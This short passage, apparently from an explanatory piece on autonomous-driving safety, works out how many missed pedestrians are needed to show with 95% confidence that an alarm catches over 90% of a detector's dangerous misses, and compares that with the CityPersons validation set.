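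That test needs more data than an overall average does. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm catches more than 90% of dangerous misses, engineers need at least 29 independent misses, and the alarm must catch all of them. If it fails to catch one, they need at least 46. At the miss rates that Feifel and colleagues measured for clearly visible pedestrians near the car, finding 29 misses would require roughly 1,500 to 1,800 such pedestrians, several times as many as the CityPersons validation images contain.
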